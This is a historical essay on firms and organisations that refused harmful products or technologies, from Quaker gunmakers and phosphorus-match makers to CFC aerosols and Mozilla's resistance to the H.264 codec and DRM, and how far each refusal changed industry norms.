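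Galton's point about taxes was part of a broader argument that nobody could take part in the industrial economy of the Midlands without contributing to war, the historian Priya Satia explains in *Featured Faculty Research*. She checked this against thousands of records and concluded that he was right, because government demand for weapons had driven much of Britain's industrial growth. His Quaker relations the Lloyds and the Barclays owned banks deeply involved in war finance, and the Lloyds had supplied iron to his gun business. The meeting sent three Friends to correct him, one of whom was named Sampson Lloyd.

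This is a strong argument that the meeting was inconsistent, but a weak one for making guns. If bankers and iron merchants also contributed to the war, they too had something to answer for. Taxes are compulsory, whereas Galton could have sold his workshops, even at a loss. It is also hard to see how soldiers abuse a musket by firing it in battle. His point about capital was better, and he and the meeting might have agreed on a delay if he had named a date or condition for leaving the trade.

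The meeting rejected his reasoning in February 1796 and ordered Birmingham Friends to take no more money from him while he made weapons. It then barred him from its business meetings and asked the quarterly meeting for help. After more fruitless visits, it disowned him on August 19, 1796. (Pearson gives the year as 1795, but the minute book has 1796.) According to the minute, the purpose was to clear the Society of the "imputation" of making instruments of war, which disownment could do even if he kept making guns.

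Galton kept attending worship. Central England Quakers report that he also seems to have kept giving money to the Quaker school at Ackworth and to the Yearly Meeting, despite the ban. Pearson thought that if the Society really took his donations, the disownment was "of a very specious character". Galton left the gun trade in 1804, eight years after the meeting disowned him. By then the wars with France had greatly increased his fortune. He became a banker, the Society readmitted him, and his family buried him in the Quaker ground in Bull Street.

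When the elder Galton withdrew from the gun trade, others completely replaced what he gave up. His son carried on the same business in the same city, and after the son left too, other Birmingham gunmakers kept the army supplied until Waterloo. Satia estimates that the British gun industry's capacity rose from tens of thousands of guns a year in the 1690s to millions by 1815. The gun trade's norm did not change. The Society's norm became stricter, but in Satia's view, singling out the younger Galton let Friends who profited less directly from war feel absolved.

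### Albright & Wilson in the First World War

The same conflict divided the board of Albright & Wilson. Arthur Albright and John Edward Wilson founded the company near Birmingham in the 1850s to make phosphorus, mostly for matches. When Albright began to supply the Swedish match industry, he obtained an assurance that nobody would use his product for military purposes, according to *Some Quaker Firms of the Nineteenth Century*. That was a workable form of selective adoption as long as the customers were match companies. (What white phosphorus did to the people who made the matches was a separate scandal.)

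By 1914 the founder's son, William Arthur Albright, was chairman. Most of the eight directors who regularly attended board meetings came from the two families, but only some were still active Quakers. The firm's chief technologist, the physicist and engineer Richard Threlfall, had never been a Quaker. The war cut off customers in Germany and elsewhere, and the firm closed most of its plants on Mondays and Saturdays. In May 1915 the government banned unlicensed exports of phosphorus except to British colonies and protectorates, threatening much of the firm's remaining trade.

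On June 1, 1915, the managers discussed a request from another chemical company for large quantities of white phosphorus for war use. That afternoon Albright gave £500 to the firm's pension fund, which the minutes describe as a defense of himself "from war transactions". Later that month the Ministry of Munitions appointed Threlfall to a committee on chemical warfare. Albright said he would leave if the firm helped with weapons experiments. His colleagues decided that Threlfall could do as he liked.

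On June 22 Threlfall reported that the firm had received a direct request for large amounts of phosphorus. Albright attended the meeting, but his brother signed the minutes as chairman. The board learned the same day that it could not afford the half-yearly dividend on ordinary shares, so the war work arrived when the firm needed the money.

Albright resigned as chairman and director on July 6. He wrote to a colleague that everyone was indirectly "involved inextricably" in the war, but that direct participation was "more than I can stand". Galton had made nearly the same point about indirect involvement in 1796 but drew the opposite conclusion. Albright's cousin Henry Lloyd Wilson resigned four days later for the same reason as Albright. The other directors said they were sorry and kept both places open. John William Wilson, a member of Parliament and Henry's brother, became chairman.

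By the end of July the firm had decided to lend the government money for the war. The August order for 350,000 grenades meant filling 20,000 a week. In September the Ministry wanted about as much phosphorus as all the firm's other customers combined. The government formally took control of the business in January 1916. The next month Albright returned his dividend and transferred his ordinary shares to Threlfall, whose grenade combined phosphorus and petrol. Albright remained chairman of the pension fund.

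| Year | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| 1915 | more than £100,000 |
| 1916 | £190,930 |
| 1917 | £113,583 |
| 1918 | £85,090 |
| 1919 | about £47,000 |
| 1921 | loss of about £22,000 |
| 1922 | about £12,000 |

The firm paid about £75,000 of its 1916 profit in tax. The workforce almost tripled to 1,355, and half of the women in the works were in the "bomb shop". The boom ended with the armistice, leaving the firm with about 500 tons of unsold phosphorus. It also had to buy back up to 1,000 tons that it had sold to the government, partly to keep it off the market. Its Swedish customers had found phosphorus in France, and a Swedish producer had started up. In March 1919 the main works at Oldbury stopped making phosphorus for at least a year, and hundreds of people lost their jobs.

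The same month, the board invited Albright to return as chairman. He declined in November. In 1920 he took back most of his shares and offered them for sale a few days later. The company continued some munitions work until at least 1926, under an arrangement in which the government agreed to buy phosphorus only from the firm. Kenneth Henry Wilson, a director who was still an active Quaker, helped with the negotiations.

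### What leaving cost the chairman

Albright gave up the chair, his board seat and the votes attached to his shares, and the shares went to the colleague most committed to weapons. In the exit model of Broccardo and colleagues, selfish investors buy what responsible ones sell, but this buyer actively favored the work Albright objected to. With Henry Lloyd Wilson also gone, the board had no known absolute pacifists left. The Quakers who stayed were willing to compromise, and non-Quaker managers gained power. The Wilson and Albright families kept most of the ownership for decades, but Quaker beliefs no longer affected what the firm made.

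He probably could not have kept the firm out of the war by staying. He had already threatened to resign while he was chairman, and his colleagues had not given way. To stop the grenades, he would have needed a majority of the board and a way to resist a government with wide powers over industry under the Defence of the Realm Act of August 1914. The Ministry had already ordered a new plant before it largely took over phosphorus production in 1917. A pacifist board might have delayed the first orders by a few weeks or months. Staying would also have meant presiding over the weapons work and signing its minutes for three years, with no real power to change it. For someone who thought direct participation in war was wrong, that was close to participating directly.

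The 1919 invitation better shows what he lost by leaving. The war was over, government control was ending, and the board wanted him back. As chairman, he could have opposed peacetime munitions work without defying the state. Success was far from certain, because he would have had to take over a company that had just grown rich on grenades and find it other income during a slump. But nobody with his convictions and standing in the family was there to argue against the work, and a Quaker director helped to arrange the contracts.

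Other Quaker firms divided similarly. At Clark, Son & Morland, which made rugs and gloves, the chairman and another director appear to have resigned by early 1916 because the firm was making gloves for ammunition workers. At Baker and Sons, which made bread machinery and, during the war, shells, Allan Richard Baker left the Society of Friends rather than the firm, and he became the firm's chairman in 1918. Quakers who put pacifism first tended to give up their companies to people who felt less strongly about it. This pattern is also relevant to modern staff who resign over military contracts.

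Albright kept his influence among Quakers. A Quaker magazine printed the notice posted in the firm's works, which explained that he and Wilson had resigned because they believed all war was wrong. *Some Quaker Firms of the Nineteenth Century* records that he chaired the Friends' relief committee for war victims until 1916 and was treasurer of another Quaker committee for more than 30 years. Even among Quakers, though, refusal to take part in war was far from universal, since nearly a third of young Quaker men enlisted to fight.

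## When did one maker's refusal of a harmful process become the industry's rule?

No gunmaker followed the elder Samuel Galton out of the arms trade, but British match manufacturers and American aerosol makers eventually gave up a harmful ingredient that one firm in each industry had refused years earlier. The refusal seems to have sped up the change in aerosols, but it probably did very little in matches, where decisions about who could use a patent mattered more.

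### Phosphorus in matches

White phosphorus, also called yellow phosphorus, is a poison that can catch fire by itself in air. From the 1830s manufacturers put it in the heads of "lucifer" matches, which lit on any rough surface. Workers who dipped or packed the matches breathed the fumes, and after three or four years some of them developed phossy jaw. The disease began with toothache, then the gums swelled, teeth fell out and the jawbone died. Some patients died too. Lehmann (2017), in *Match-making in Britain from 1827 to 1910*, describes a girl who started in a match factory at nine and lost most of her lower jaw at 13.

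Heating white phosphorus to about 288°C in a closed vessel turns it into red phosphorus. This form is not poisonous when pure and does not ignite from friction, according to Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Lundström brothers in Sweden put red phosphorus on a strip on the outside of the box, so that the match would light only there. They sold the British rights to this safety match to Bryant & May for £100, and the firm set up its first factory to make it. But British shoppers preferred matches they could strike anywhere, and by 1880 Bryant & May was one of the largest producers of white phosphorus matches. In 1898 two French chemists found a substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide, a compound of phosphorus and sulfur that was not poisonous and worked in a strike-anywhere match.

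### The Salvation Army's factory

The Salvation Army, a Christian mission that also ran shelters and workshops for the poor, opened a factory in 1891 that made only safety matches. It paid 25 to 50% more than other employers for making matches and boxes. Its motives were probably mixed. In 1888 a local vicar had told a House of Lords committee that the Army itself took part in badly paid matchbox making. The founder's son denied it, but Janssen, in *‘Buy Cheap, Buy Dear!’*, thinks the accusation probably influenced the Army's choice of industry. According to The Salvation Army's *‘Matches and Morals’*, the plan for the factory came from Frank Smith, a member with ties to the labor movement who hoped to undermine the big match firms.

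Janssen says the factory's matches cost twice as much as ordinary ones. An August 1893 notice in one of the organization's newspapers gives the same ratio, listing safety matches at 2½d (old pence) a dozen boxes and white phosphorus matches at 1¼d. In *The Matchstick Factory*, a short article in a Salvation Army magazine, Francis says they cost three times as much. Both could be right for different boxes, because the factory sold several kinds. In September 1897 a dozen large boxes cost 7d, a dozen medium boxes 5d, and a dozen boxes of the Briton, a brand the factory had registered in 1894, 2d.

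The organization's newspapers listed the shops that stocked its matches and printed stories about deaths from phossy jaw. Members of its British Match Consumers' League promised to "worry" their grocer at least twice a week until he stocked the matches. But the director of its social work admitted in 1893 that many of its supporters still bought the cheap kind. The best customers were members of other churches, cooperatives and trade unions. Janssen suggests that the organization misjudged how poor its members were, and its newspapers seem not to have reached the wealthier people who could have paid more. The factory had run into the break-even limit on very ethical firms, since too few buyers would pay the extra cost of making matches ethically. It closed temporarily in December 1894.

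By 1899 the Salvation Army's match factory had 65 workers and room for 300. British match factories had employed 4,152 people two years earlier, so its share of the workforce was about 1.6%, and would have been only about 7% at full capacity.

Sources disagree about who took over the Salvation Army's match factory. According to *The Salvation Army match factory*, production probably wound down early in 1900, and the British Match Company took over the works on November 26, 1901, using it as a registered office until 1903. Francis writes that Bryant & May bought the factory that month and agreed to use only red phosphorus and to keep wages up. The first account looks more reliable because it gives an exact date, names the buyer's managing director and traces the building's later use. Francis cites no document and also describes the chemist Robert Boyle, who was Irish, as French. If Bryant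 & May did agree to those terms, the one about phosphorus would have changed little, because the firm stopped using yellow phosphorus in 1901 anyway, according to the Science Museum Group's *Bryant & May ‘Pearl’ safety matches, London, England, 1890-1940*.

### What brought the British ban

The Salvation Army presented the closure as a victory, arguing that commercial manufacturers had adopted its practices and made the factory unnecessary. Some had stopped using white phosphorus by 1901, but many London factories continued for years.

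The best-known event in the match trade's history, the 1888 strike at Bryant & May, was mainly a protest by women and girls against low pay and fines, and had little to do with phosphorus. The strikers won better pay. The strike also interested newspapers in match factories, which had consequences later.

In 1892 the *Star*, a London newspaper, reported that Bryant & May had paid a worker with phossy jaw to stay at home and then refused to take her back. The Home Office investigated and found 11 cases. Visiting inspectors had not seen them because the firm removed sick workers and had its own doctors treat them at home. The government responded with rules on separate rooms, washing facilities and medical certificates. In 1898 the *Star* discovered a death that the firm had not reported, and an official found 47 cases over 20 years, 9 of them fatal. The time limit for prosecution was six months,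 so the government could charge the firm over only one case. The court imposed the maximum fines, a total of £25 9s.

Ministers still did not ban white phosphorus. They feared that a ban would close factories in one of the poorest parts of London, lose export markets and bring in lucifers from abroad. Sesquisulfide weakened these arguments, because a manufacturer could now give up white phosphorus and still sell the kind of match customers wanted. Bryant & May obtained the patent and had been using the new compound for about a year when it called for a ban in January 1901. Lehmann suggests that the firm may have changed its position out of real concern for its workers, or because it hoped a ban would put smaller rivals out of business.

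Those rivals did not have the patent, and many of them kept using white phosphorus. When seven European countries agreed at Berne in 1906 to ban white phosphorus matches, Britain stayed out, partly for this reason. Parliament passed its own ban in 1908, with a provision that gave any manufacturer who applied access to the patented process. (Lehmann dates the ban from January 1, 1910, and other accounts from the end of that year. The difference may be extra time that shopkeepers had to clear their stock.)

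Other countries' laws help in judging how much the factory mattered.

| Date | Country | Measure against white phosphorus matches |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1870s | Finland, Denmark, Switzerland | National bans |
| 1906 | Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Netherlands | Berne treaty |
| 1908 | Britain | Ban, with access to the patented substitute |
| 1912 | United States | Prohibitive tax and a ban on imports |

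Britain was late to ban white phosphorus, but the first three bans elsewhere came about 20 years before the factory opened, and a small works in London is unlikely to have influenced the governments that met at Berne. People already knew that matches could be made without white phosphorus, because Bryant & May had owned the British rights to the safety match since the 1850s. The factory's defenders still credit it with proving this, and its founder, William Booth, did take members of Parliament and journalists around it. People still doubted whether a manufacturer could make safety matches, pay good wages and stay in business, and the factory's closure suggested that it could not.

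Janssen finds no direct evidence that the factory advanced the law. It may have raised public awareness, since even people who never bought the matches read about phossy jaw. The newspaper investigations probably did more, because they published names, revealed deaths and led to a conviction. The timing best fits the arrival of an acceptable substitute, followed by a way for every manufacturer to use it. Without the Salvation Army, Britain would probably have banned white phosphorus at about the same time.

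### How a patent holder moved the American industry

In 1909 John Andrews of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a research and lobbying group, began investigating phossy jaw in the United States. He studied 15 factories and identified 100 cases. The federal Bureau of Labor published his report in 1910 with photographs of the victims' faces, according to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*. The United States had refused to join the Berne treaty, so Andrews began lobbying Congress for a U.S. law.

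The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on sesquisulfide matches. President William Howard Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did so on January 28, 1911, opening the process to its competitors. On April 9, 1912, Congress passed a tax of 2 cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches made after July 1, 1913, which manufacturers would have to pay with stamps on the packages. The tax was high enough to work as a ban, since 2 cents was about a penny at the exchange rate of the time, and a dozen whole boxes of lucifers had sold for 1¼d in London in 1893.

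Diamond gave up the profit from keeping rivals away from a safe process, so it was not abstaining in the strict sense. If only Diamond could have made a safe strike-anywhere match, the tax would have forced every other manufacturer to buy a license on Diamond's terms, fall back on safety matches or close. Those manufacturers would have had good reason to fight the bill, and members of Congress could have objected that it handed the market to one company. Once Diamond let anyone use sesquisulfide, its competitors could survive the tax by changing their recipe.

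Giving up the patent alone might not have been enough, because a manufacturer that found white phosphorus cheaper or more convenient could have kept using it and undersold those that switched. The tax removed that option for all manufacturers at once.

The Salvation Army could not have spread its practice by releasing a patent, because its rivals already knew how to make safety matches but lacked customers willing to buy them. Releasing a patent spreads a norm when the patent is the main obstacle, as it was for strike-anywhere matches.

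It is harder to say how much of the American outcome Diamond caused. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the tax, the association's campaign and the availability of sesquisulfide. The British case suggests that Congress could have made the change without Diamond's cooperation by writing access to the patent into the law. That might have taken longer, and the company could have fought it in court, so Diamond may have brought the change forward by some years, though it probably did not decide whether the change would happen.

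### SC Johnson and the aerosol can

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols such as hairspray and deodorant, which then accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide. The industry reacted fiercely, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Manufacturers paid for full-page advertisements that questioned the science, and one trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

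On June 17, 1975, Sam Johnson, head of the household products company SC Johnson, announced that it had removed CFC propellants from all its production lines. He did not claim the science was settled, and the company's own scientists had told him only that the theory might be right. This was selective adoption in the terms used here, because the company kept making aerosols but refused one kind of propellant.

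SC Johnson's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says the company stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no alternative propellant and left the British antiperspirant market, which it led at the time. Other executives called Johnson reckless, and one shouted at a meeting that Johnson would ruin the industry. Giving up a leading position is fairly good evidence that the motive was not only commercial, although nobody outside the company seems to have estimated the loss. The company also benefited commercially. It advertised that its cans contained nothing "claimed to harm the ozone layer", and it later saved millions of dollars because propane and isobutane were cheaper than CFCs.

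Gillette and other competitors soon brought out CFC-free products and advertised them against the old kind. Almost every American company had switched before the federal ban on non-essential uses in 1978. On July 10, 1975, about three weeks after Johnson's announcement, the Consumer Product Safety Commission said it had turned down a petition to ban CFC propellants. Federal agencies proposed a phaseout only after demand had begun to fall.

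SC Johnson's refusal was only one reason the American industry gave up CFCs. Some aerosol companies had been moving to hydrocarbon propellants since before 1974, customers were boycotting CFC sprays, and Oregon had banned them. The switch also paid for itself, and in Mexico the aerosol industry led a similar transition because the alternatives cost so much less. But low cost did not persuade everyone. European manufacturers insisted that no alternatives existed, even though the European aerosols sold in America were free of CFCs after the US ban, and most of Europe kept using CFC sprays into the 1980s. This suggests that public pressure and competitors' advertising, which SC Johnson did a lot to start, changed the American norm years earlier than prices alone would have.

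The effect on total CFC use was smaller. Other buyers may have taken up some of the CFCs that SC Johnson stopped buying. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the loss of aerosol sales left American producers with too much capacity, and that inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosol use. Low prices probably helped, but Andersen and colleagues put more weight on the producers' aggressive marketing.

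### Why DuPont waited until 1988

DuPont made more than half of America's CFCs and had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1975 it voluntarily promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Until then it would keep producing them, and it would judge for itself when the condition had been met.

For a decade DuPont judged the evidence against CFCs insufficient. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider controls in 1980, the company helped organize an industry group to resist them. It also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two DuPont scientists began a review in June 1986, and they found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly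 reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on emissions, but said it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It added that substitutes could be ready in about five years, but that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to produce them. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough and wanted rules that would favor it.

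Their suspicion had some basis. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interest shaped its position. CFCs had become a low-margin business, while the company expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and face less competition. Buyers would pay that much only if a rule made CFCs unavailable to everyone. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". SC Johnson's refusal may therefore have influenced DuPont indirectly, because the fall in aerosol sales had helped make CFCs less worth defending.

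In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported the treaty but would not stop production altogether. Three US senators asked it to do so in February 1988, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in March. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account, his letter said that the company stood by its 1975 promise. Three weeks later, DuPont agreed to stop production.

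In between, an international review called the Ozone Trends Panel had reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. These findings probably explain when DuPont gave way. The company had not changed its position in October 1987, when an expedition traced the Antarctic losses mainly to chlorine chemicals. But in 1986 it had defended its long wait by citing measurements that showed no lasting change in total global ozone over 20 years, and the panel's findings made that argument much harder to sustain. The prospect of profitable substitutes also made giving way much less costly.

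DuPont intended to sell its substitutes, but some companies that used CFCs as cleaning solvents acted more like Diamond had with its match patent. AT&T and Nortel worked with the Environmental Protection Agency to organize a group of electronics companies to develop replacements, and they shared the technology and know-how with other firms around the world. Governments kept strengthening the treaty, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Some of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and DuPont later supported phasing those out as well.

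## Did media companies that refused a technology keep their say over it?

Match manufacturers could accept a ban on white phosphorus once they had a safe match that customers liked and that any of them could make. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had no substitute that good when it was refusing to support a patented video format in 2010. It reluctantly agreed to support the format two years later, and did the same with copy protection in 2014. Between those two decisions, it started work on a video format that anyone could use without paying, and that work went into a format that Netflix now uses heavily.

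### Why Firefox would not play H.264

A codec is software or circuitry that compresses a video to send over the internet, then decompresses it on the viewer's device. Both ends need the same codec, so website owners favor codecs that most browsers can play, and browser makers favor codecs that most websites use. The leading codec was H.264, which about four in five web videos still used in 2018 (Mann 2018, *Mozilla*). An organization called MPEG LA licensed the H.264 patents.

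Browsers had long left video to plug-ins, separate programs such as Adobe's Flash. HTML5, a new version of the language of web pages, let browsers play video themselves, so each browser maker had to decide which codecs to include. In January 2010 YouTube and Vimeo began offering HTML5 video in H.264, which Apple's Safari and Google's Chrome could play but Mozilla's Firefox could not. OSNews' *Mozilla explains why it doesn't license h264* reported that Mike Shaver, Mozilla's vice president of engineering, attributed the decision not to buy a license to the cost and the codec's closed nature.

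The second reason was moral. Firefox is free software, so anyone who receives the code may change it and pass it on. In *Video, Freedom And Mozilla*, O'Callahan (2010), who worked on Firefox's video code, explained that a person who did so should not lose any of the browser's functions, but that MPEG LA could still stop someone from distributing a codec even if the software's license allowed it. He thought Mozilla could probably have found a patent license that obeyed the letter of its software licenses, but he rejected this as a violation of their spirit. He also worried that small publishers might have to hire lawyers before putting a few videos on a website.

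One compromise was to let Firefox use whatever codecs a computer already had. O'Callahan opposed this too, because most Windows users at the time had no H.264 codec and he thought Mozilla had leverage over codecs in the browser but not in the operating system. The outcome of the refusal depended on whether Mozilla really had that leverage.

### How Flash hid the refusal

Mozilla and the browser maker Opera had backed an alternative codec, Ogg Theora, since 2007, but few websites needed it. A web page could list several ways to play a video, and a browser that could not use the first would try the next. Most publishers made a single H.264 file and listed Flash as the fallback, so Firefox users watched the same file through Flash. Eich (2012), in *Video, Mobile, and the Open Web*, admitted that Mozilla relied "on Flash to implement H.264 for Firefox users". Flash therefore replaced close to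 100% of the H.264 playback that Mozilla had refused to provide, and did so inside Firefox itself. Publishers lost hardly any viewers by ignoring Mozilla, so they had little reason to pay for a second copy of each video in Theora.

O'Callahan had pointed to the Flash fallback as a reason users would not suffer much in the short term, but the fallback also removed most of the pressure on websites.

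Google helped less than had seemed likely. It bought On2, whose VP8 codec became part of an open format called WebM, and announced in January 2011 that Chrome would drop H.264 within a couple of months, but it had not done so by March 2012. YouTube had converted at most about half of its videos to WebM and did not use the format for videos with advertisements. Eich, then Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that even if Google kept its promise, few people would notice, because Chrome came with Flash.

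Mozilla gave up its refusal of H.264 because of phones. Adobe announced that it would stop developing Flash for them, and phones had chips that decoded H.264 with far less battery power than other methods. Mozilla was about to release a better Firefox for Android and its own phone operating system, and neither could fall back on Flash to play H.264 video. Eich wrote that Mozilla could not reject H.264 "and survive the shift to mobile", and that without users it would have no influence over open standards. Mitchell Baker, who chaired Mozilla, supported the change in *Video, user experience and our mission* (Lizard Wrangler, 2012), citing the quality of users' experience. Mozilla chose to use the decoders already on people's devices, the compromise O'Callahan had opposed. Later Cisco, a maker of network equipment, supplied a free H.264 module that spared Mozilla the license fees.

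The codec can explain little of Chrome's rise, although a common account is that users left Firefox because it would not play their videos. Videos still played in desktop Firefox during the years when Chrome gained most of its ground. Chrome's share of web use rose from 8.6% to 19.4% in the year to May 2011, according to StatCounter's *Firefox 4 becomes leading Firefox version* (2011), and a year later Chrome became the most-used browser, as Mangalindan reported in *The browser wars are back!* (2012). Eich's argument was a forecast about phone users whom Mozilla had not yet won.

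One reader replied to Eich's post, asking how long it would be before Mozilla accepted Hollywood's copy protection as well. Mozilla did so 26 months later.

### Copy-protected video

Film studios require streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what viewers can do with a video, such as copying it. In 2013 Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed building support for DRM into browsers through Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Sivonen explains in *What is EME?* that the standard defines how a program on a web page passes messages to a Content Decryption Module, a separate component that unlocks the video, but does not contain the DRM itself. The module uses those messages to get the key from the streaming service's server, then decrypts the film. Its code is secret because someone who could read and change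 it could make it save an unprotected copy.

In *The Bridge of Khazad-DRM*, Eich (2013) called DRM "profoundly hostile" to users, open-source software and browser makers that did not sell DRM. Mozilla preferred watermarking, which marks each stream with the viewer's identity. A service can then trace an illegal copy without stopping people from moving a film between their own devices.

In May 2014 Mozilla adopted EME anyway. Andreas Gal, its new chief technology officer, gave the reasons in a post (Mozilla, 2014). Google and Microsoft already supported the standard, and the plug-ins that had played protected films in Firefox were disappearing. Protected services could account for more than 30% of the data North Americans downloaded, and Mozilla expected many people to switch browsers to use them. In Mozilla's *DRM and the Challenge of Serving Users*, Baker wrote that Mozilla alone could not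 change the industry on DRM.

Mozilla could not avoid DRM, so it tried to contain it. Firefox ran Adobe's closed module inside an open-source sandbox, a program that restricts what another program can do. The module received encrypted video and returned pictures, but could not reach the user's hard drive or the network. DRM systems usually identify a device by collecting details about it. The sandbox instead gave Adobe's module a made-up identifier, different for each website, so that sites could not use it to track people from one to another.

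This was selective adoption, and Mozilla promised that users could leave the module off. Mozilla was less careful at first about how it delivered the module. According to gHacks' *Firefox 52*, Firefox downloaded it automatically until version 47, when it began waiting until someone visited a site that needed it.

The sandbox also had a drawback for free software. The module would not work unless the program hosting it was identical to Mozilla's own. People could still change that program's code, but they would lose protected video unless they made their own arrangement with Adobe. O'Callahan had wanted to spare people who modified Firefox this kind of loss.

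### Mozilla and its critics

According to ZDNet's *Mozilla begrudgingly decides to adopt Adobe's DRM*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that "the last holdout for the open web has fallen". The EFF objected that DRM made it legally risky to report security bugs, and that Mozilla had designed the feature in secret without consulting its community. It also rejected the idea that Mozilla was merely giving in to an industry it could not change, arguing that one company after another was making the same compromise and that together these compromises were changing personal computing.

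The dispute depends on what Netflix and the studios would have done if Firefox had held out after the plug-ins disappeared. Firefox's refusal to support H.264 is an imperfect guide, because Flash still played those videos for Firefox users, and no plug-in would have played Netflix's films. Viewers would have had to give up the films or switch browsers, which is free and takes minutes. To let them watch in Firefox, Netflix would have had to persuade the studios to drop a condition of their licenses. I think Mozilla was probably right that the main result would have been people leaving Firefox, although it published no estimate of how many.

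Gal had hoped that adopting EME would give Mozilla a chance to shape DRM. Mozilla did shape how DRM ran in Firefox, but the standard did not become much friendlier to users. The EFF, a member of the W3C, offered to drop its opposition if the other members promised not to use DRM law against people such as security researchers unless those members had some other legal claim. The W3C's leaders rejected the offer, and the consortium defended the decision by pointing out that an overwhelming majority of participants had opposed the promise. In 2017, after the first appeal in the consortium's history, 58.4% voted to publish the standard, according to Cory Doctorow of the EFF, quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017).

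In its resignation letter, the EFF claimed that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea. Even if they had, they were voting on behalf of their employers. In the economic model of exit and voice, staying to argue is the better choice when most voters lose little personally from reform, but several of these members had large businesses that depended on protected video.

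That same year, Firefox stopped downloading Adobe's module after adding support for Google's equivalent, Widevine. Mozilla therefore came to depend on closed code from its largest rival to play protected films.

### Did AV1 restore Mozilla's influence?

In 2012, the year it stopped refusing H.264, Mozilla began developing a royalty-free codec called Daala. Its engineers looked for areas crowded with patents and chose methods that worked differently. In 2015 Mozilla helped found the Alliance for Open Media with Google, Microsoft, Netflix, Amazon, Cisco and Intel. Mozilla's *Forging an Alliance for Royalty-Free Video* describes a plan to share technology and the work of checking patents. The alliance released AV1 in 2018.

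Mozilla contributed to AV1's design, but its share was limited. Nathan Egge, who managed Mozilla's Daala team, told Ozer (2018), in *NAB 2018*, that three important parts of AV1 came from the team. One predicts a picture's colors from its brightness, another packs the compressed data more tightly, and the third is part of a filter that cleans up the image. Mozilla acknowledges that AV1 is largely Google's VP9 code, with tools added from Daala, Cisco's Thor and other projects.

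The alliance's members had commercial reasons to want a free codec. Netflix, Amazon and YouTube stream huge amounts of video, and the license terms for H.265 (also called HEVC), the successor to H.264, were expensive and unpredictable. Google had already given away two codecs. It would probably have released another without Mozilla, and the big streaming companies would have had good reason to use it. Mozilla seems to have contributed to a change that was already coming rather than caused it.

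It is also unclear whether Mozilla had to give in on H.264 to get this role. Eich argued that a browser without users has no influence on standards. But Cisco had no major browser and still contributed one of the codecs that went into AV1, so good engineers and a working design may have mattered most. Mozilla's Daala team could write code whether or not Firefox played H.264. If Firefox had collapsed on phones, Mozilla might have had no money to pay them, but this is speculation, since Mozilla never tried refusing H.264 on phones.

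Having a substitute did make a later refusal easier. Asked in 2018 when Firefox would support HEVC, Egge replied, "Hopefully never." Chrome added it in 2022 while Mozilla was still resisting, according to Neowin's *Firefox 134 finally gets Windows hardware H.265 support*. In January 2025, Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025) announced HEVC support on Windows through the computer's own hardware. By then Mozilla had resisted HEVC for years longer than it had resisted H.264.

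AV1 has gone some way toward changing the industry's norm. It carried about 30% of Netflix's on-demand viewing in late 2025, although H.264 still carried more, according to Streaming Media Blog's *Netflix Says AV1 Codec Now Powers 30% of Netflix VOD Streaming* (2025). Its successor, AV2, came out in 2026 and is expected to compress video about 30% better than AV1, according to TechSpot's *AV2 promises 30% better compression than AV1 and costs nothing to use* (2026).

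Courts are now considering whether the new codecs are free to use. In March 2026 the audio and video company Dolby sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over its use of video codecs. Access Advance (2026), which licenses patents for Dolby and others, argues that the alliance's members do not own every patent that AV1 uses and cannot waive other companies' rights. The US suit began with HEVC patents, and a separate case in Brazil concerns AV1 (ip fray, *Dolby doubles down on Snap*, 2026). Snap has since sued Dolby and Access Advance in Britain (michael7924, *VDP Pool Faces First Challenge as Snap Sues Dolby, Access Advance*, 2026). If Dolby wins, the alliance will have lowered the cost of web video without removing patent holders' power over it.

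O'Callahan's warning about H.264 has partly come true. Fees did not cripple web video, but Streaming Media's *H.264 Streaming Fees* (2026) found that the largest platforms taking out new licenses now face a list price of $4.5 million a year, up from a cap of $100,000. The smallest platforms still pay no more than $100,000.

Firefox has survived, but with a much smaller market share. StatCounter gave it 25% of web use in the United States in May 2011. Its worldwide share in September 2026 was 2.8%, or 6.11% on desktop computers, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). These figures cover different places and mixes of devices, but the fall is too large to be explained by those differences alone. PiunikaWeb (2026) pointed out that Mozilla's own counts of monthly users have been largely stable recently. Giving way on H.264 and DRM may have slowed the decline, but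 it did not win back the share of users that had once let Firefox change the web.

### The Daily News and The Star

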